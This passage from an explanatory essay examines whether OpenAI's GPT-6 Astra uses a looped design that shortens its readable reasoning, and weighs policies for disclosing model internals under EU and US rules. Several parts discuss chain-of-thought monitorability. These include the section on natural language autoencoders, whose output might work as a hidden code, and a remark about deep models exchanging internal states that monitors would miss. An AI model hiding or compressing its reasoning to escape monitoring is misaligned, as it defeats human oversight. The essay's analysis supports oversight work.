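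Pachocki's third cause, improved pretraining, doesn't rule out a loop either. If looping made the pretrained model better at answering without writing out its reasoning, that would count as improved pretraining. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause. Mowshowitz guesses that Astra's general ability would explain a result of five to nine minutes on the institute's mathematics test, which leaves a factor of three or more unexplained. That is one person's extrapolation, and a change in the training data could account for the difference.

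Raschka sides with OpenAI on looping. Stronger models usually need fewer words because they make fewer mistakes, and Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to do equally well. OpenAI's earlier research suggests that Sol's brevity may make it much harder to interpret, though nobody seems to think so. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a small model that thought for longer could match a larger one that thought briefly, and was easier to monitor. Raschka is right that a model doesn't need a loop to write less, but writing less may make it harder to monitor whatever the reason.

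OpenAI could test its explanation by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they loop. If Astra does loop, OpenAI could also run it with fewer passes and see whether it writes more. It offered no such comparison with its denial, and until it does, nobody outside the company can measure whether, or how much, architecture contributes. The monitoring problem exists whatever its cause. At the launch, Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would have to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by getting models to write more or by examining their internal activity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

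### A useful fact and a wrong explanation

The Information's report apparently led OpenAI to disclose a depth figure for Astra that it had not planned to release. Pachocki gave the figure in direct reply to the reporting, and although it was vague, it was enough to show that Astra was not the neuralese model people had feared. OpenAI would presumably have published the monitorability results anyway, since a long chapter of the system card can't have been written in two days.

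Meanwhile, a wrong account of the design was reaching a much larger audience. Kahn told Fortune's readers that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer. If that were true of Astra, it would have no chain of thought to monitor. In fact, looping only adds computation before each token, so a looped model can write as much reasoning as any other. The UK AI Security Institute read Astra's raw reasoning and could generally understand it, though it was more compressed than that of earlier models. TNW reported more vaguely that OpenAI may have deliberately limited visibility into the model's outputs to improve its abilities, and noted that the company had not confirmed this.

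This misunderstanding could do harm even if Astra is looped. Pachocki and Carroll both worried that other labs would believe OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, and would stop protecting it in their own models to avoid falling behind.

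## How much of a model's internals to publish, and to whom

OpenAI could have settled much of the argument over Astra with a few more sentences about its design, but competitors as well as safety researchers would have read them. A developer has roughly four options: publish everything, publish a summary of the facts that matter for safety, brief regulators or auditors in confidence, or say nothing. The table shows what each option gives the people affected.

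| Policy | Researchers | Competitors | People who want to misuse AI | Overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Can study, change and retrain the model | Get the design, the recipe and a working model | Get a model whose refusals they can remove | Can check every claim, but can't recall the model |
| Publish a safety summary | Get a few figures to compare | Learn little about the design | Gain almost nothing | Get early warning, if the figures are true |
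| Tell regulators in confidence | Gain nothing directly | Gain nothing unless it leaks | Gain nothing unless it leaks | Get details they can act on |
| Say nothing | Have to measure or guess | Have to measure, guess or hire | Gain nothing | Have to rely on testing the model's behaviour |

### What companies disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 AI companies on how much they reveal, using 100 yes-or-no questions about matters such as training data, energy use and risk tests. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

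The fall from 58 is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the team made several of the others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. For six companies that did not agree, including Anthropic, the team searched public documents and may have missed some disclosures. The scores also cover models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they don't show what companies disclosed about Mythos or Astra.

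Four of the questions concern the model itself: its basic properties (including size and architecture), a detailed description of its architecture, any models it derives from, and the computing power it needs for a set task. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney scored zero on all four. Google got no credit for saying that Gemini 2.5 is a mixture of experts, because a company had to disclose all the basic properties to earn that point. Five companies described their architecture in detail. Judging by the published scores, these were the five with open-weight flagship models, and none of the eight with closed models did so.

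A company can be open about design and secretive about safety, or the reverse. Alibaba scored 75% on questions about its model and zero on those about risks, while OpenAI scored zero on its model and 60% on risks. The total score doesn't show this difference because every question counts equally, whether about risk tests or the company's organisation chart.

### Publishing everything

IBM comes closest to this among the companies in the index. It earned every point for data, computing and training methods, and was the only one to release its training code. Most open-weight developers publish much less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. However, a public consortium in Switzerland has released a model's weights, data and training code.

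The best argument for publishing everything is that outsiders would no longer have to trust the developer. If OpenAI had published Astra's weights, researchers could test for themselves whether its design made it harder to monitor. They could also look for problems that nobody at OpenAI had thought to test for.

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that the developer can't take them back. If someone discovers a year later that the model is good at designing weapons, copies will already be on thousands of computers. This matters most for the strongest models, because a weaker one adds little to what people can already download. IBM therefore risks less by publishing its weights than Anthropic would. IBM estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million in total, and nobody has restricted Granite because of its hacking ability.

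A developer could also publish the design and training recipe but keep the weights private. This would do little for most people who want to misuse AI, since they couldn't afford the training, but competitors would get most of what they want. Researchers would get less, because they couldn't check that the company had used the published design.

### Publishing a safety summary

Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth was a vague disclosure of this kind. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose opaque serial depth in a standard form. It thinks the most important figure is the greatest depth a model reaches in use, and that the greatest depth at which the model would still work well could also be informative. It also wants companies to say whether they trained the model on the outputs of much deeper models, since the model might inherit some of their dangers.

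A good summary gives overseers the information they need without helping competitors. For example, a 32-layer model looped twice has the same depth as an ordinary 64-layer one, so a rival who saw only the depth couldn't tell which design the company had used. Wan and colleagues also ask companies to describe how they protect their weights from theft, and think companies can do so at the requested level of detail with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe these protections.

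However, the company chooses what to summarise, and the public can't check the result. A single figure can also miss a danger. Redwood Research concedes that its measure would not detect it if very deep models began exchanging internal states with one another instead of text. A summary is much more useful if someone independent has seen the full design and can confirm that the summary is accurate and leaves out nothing important.

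### Telling regulators in confidence

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of what they must prepare for the authorities, and the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* reproduces the list for companies that build products on a model. Both lists include the model's architecture and number of parameters.

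The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply. Its *Model Documentation Form*, which also circulates separately, specifies how much detail each recipient gets.

| Information | EU's AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | About 20 words | About 20 words | About 20 words |
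| Main design choices | About 100 words | About 100 words | Nothing |
| Parameter count | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computing used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |

Developers must give companies that build on the model the part of this information meant for them, without waiting for a request. The authorities must request their part and state their legal basis and purpose. All recipients must protect trade secrets. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information but does not require it.

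Most recipients would learn little about a disputed design from these entries. The form's example of an architecture is "a transformer architecture", which would be true of Astra with or without a loop. The highest range for the parameter count is "more than 1 trillion", which includes all three earlier estimates for GPT-5.5. Only the AI Office could find out which estimate was closest.

The code has stricter rules for the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under these rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that has signed the code sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the EU market. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim version first and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The company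 may remove only what national security law requires it to. The report includes a high-level description of the architecture and covers changes that could affect risk, such as a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency or ability, or a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

OpenAI has signed the code. If it put Astra on the EU market in early September and followed these rules, the AI Office should have had a description of the architecture by late that month, while outsiders were still arguing about it. The public can't tell whether this happened. The Act's duty of confidentiality, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, protects trade secrets and source code.

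Confidential reporting gives regulators details that a company would never publish, and lets them check its public summaries. But the public has to trust the regulators, who may not have the staff to use what they receive. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow developments at the frontier, and wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. An official who knew a rumour was false might also be unable to say so without revealing a trade secret.

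Companies may dispute how much regulators are entitled to see. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 German competition case in which the court required any disclosure of trade secrets to be suitable, necessary and appropriate. The AI Act gives the Commission broad formal powers. It can request access to a model it is evaluating, including source code, according to a 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex. But these powers are new. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, a month before Astra's release.

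American state laws require less disclosure about design. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can remove trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The state's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires developers to disclose a model's architecture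 or parameter count, even in confidence.

### Saying nothing

Silence protects secrets that may be worth months of progress, and it works best when it is consistent. If Anthropic denied every false rumour about Mythos and declined to comment on the true ones, people would soon learn that "no comment" meant yes. A company that never comments on rumours avoids this, but has to leave the false ones uncorrected.

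Secrecy about the model's internals mostly harms overseers, who have to judge the model by its behaviour. They can learn a lot that way, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Astra, but they can't tell whether the next version will be able to hide much more of its reasoning. Secrecy also leaves the public with guesses such as OpenMythos and no official account to compare them with.

Nick Bostrom made a more general case for some secrecy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, partly because more people could use the technology. Openness could also make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

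Bostrom's main long-term worry was that openness about science and code would make the race between developers closer. For example, a company that is six months ahead can spend four months making its model safer and still be first. If publishing its methods cuts its lead to three months, it would lose that lead by doing the same safety work, so it may skip the work. Openness about safety techniques and goals doesn't have this drawback, so Bostrom considered both probably good in the short and long term.

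This argument works only if the leader would use its lead to work on safety. Anthropic did so to some extent when it restricted Mythos Preview. If a company used its lead to release stronger models sooner, the public would gain little from its secrecy. The effect of publishing also depends on how much is revealed. By the *SMELT* estimates, revealing a looped design would shorten a six-month lead without ending it. Revealing a complete training recipe could shorten the lead much more.

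Bostrom's distinction supports publishing a safety summary rather than full openness or silence. Together with a confidential report that lets a regulator check it, the summary would give overseers most of what they need while placing a modest burden on the company.

### Publishing research on how models work inside

Safety researchers face a similar choice about their own discoveries. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained model's weights and internal states do. It could help people detect a model that is deceiving them, but someone who understands how a model works may also see how to build a better one.

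Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that there is no general answer, and that the decision depends on how much a result helps safety compared with how easily people can use it to make models more capable. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and first showing high-risk work to a few trusted people and organisations.

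Their concern had some basis. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on this behaviour to find out why a rival type of model was worse at language, then designed a new layer that largely fixed the weakness. This shows that interpretability can give designers useful ideas, but their model did not replace the transformer, so it does not show that interpretability has sped up progress very much.

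Interpretability has since become more commercial. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged other companies to invest more in it and said Anthropic would try to turn it into a commercial advantage, especially with customers who need explanations for a model's decisions. Commercial interest brings the field money, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their best results private, including some that would help safety researchers elsewhere.

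Natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, turn a model's internal states into written descriptions, but might also be used to hide its reasoning. Redwood Research does not count such text as readable if training has strongly optimised it to carry as much information about those states as possible. The words might look ordinary while working as a code. This risk doesn't mean the method should have stayed secret, since overseers badly need ways to read internal states, but it does support Hobbhahn and Chan's view that researchers should judge each result separately.

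### A standard for publishing guesses

An outsider who publishes a guess usually has no secret to protect, so the main duty is to avoid misleading people. The mistakes that followed OpenMythos and the estimates of model size suggest six rules:

- Mark each claim, and not just the page, as measured, reported or guessed.
- Give a confidence, preferably as a number, and check that no detail comes out more likely than the design it depends on.
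- Credit borrowed results in the same sentence. "Parcae's 770-million-parameter model" is harder to mistake for Gomez's work than "a 770-million-parameter model".
- Say in advance what would refute the guess.
- Correct the guess when facts arrive, with a dated note at the top that gives the old claim and the new one.
- Choose a name that does not suggest an origin. "OpenMythos" sounds like an open version of Anthropic's model, whereas "Looped Transformer Sketch" would describe what Gomez wrote.

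In the *OpenMythos* README, Gomez writes of early stopping that "Mythos almost certainly has some version of this". With illustrative probabilities, a version that follows the rules could read:

> Claude Mythos may be a looped transformer (about 20% likely). If it is, it probably lets easy tokens leave the loop early (80%), as in Dehghani and colleagues' *Universal Transformers* (2018). This second guess is wrong if every token gets the same number of passes.

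The overall probability is then 16%. The new version can also be tested without relying on Anthropic. If tokens can leave the loop early, hard ones should take longer to appear than easy ones, and someone with access to Mythos could time them. Equal times would count against the guess, but a difference would support it only weakly, because other software can speed up easy tokens, for example by having a small model draft them for the large one to check.

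These rules make a guess more honest but not necessarily safe to publish. Someone who has measured a real secret, or received a training recipe from an employee, should also consider who could use it. Carlini's team warned the companies before publishing its attack, which is roughly what Hobbhahn and Chan recommend for risky research. Gomez had less reason to wait, because OpenMythos combined ideas that were already public.

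### Labels that get lost in retelling

One objection is that careful labels are pointless because people who repeat a claim will drop them. Headline writers turned "theoretical reconstruction" into "recreates", and they could also drop "about 20% likely".

People can also repeat a label but apply it to the wrong thing. An entry titled *OpenMythos* on the site Openflows correctly warns that the project is not evidence of how Anthropic built its model. But it then describes Claude Mythos as a "theoretical construct", as if Anthropic's model did not exist. The shared name makes this mistake easy, which is another reason to give the project a different name.

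Labels are more likely to be repeated if they are part of the claim, as in the rewritten sentence, or part of the project's one-line description. If the description had been "An untested guess at how Claude Mythos might work", every site that listed the repository would have shown the warning.

Some people will still remove the warning, but a journalist or regulator who traces the claim to its source will learn what kind of evidence the author had and how confident they were. Adding this information would have taken Gomez perhaps an hour.
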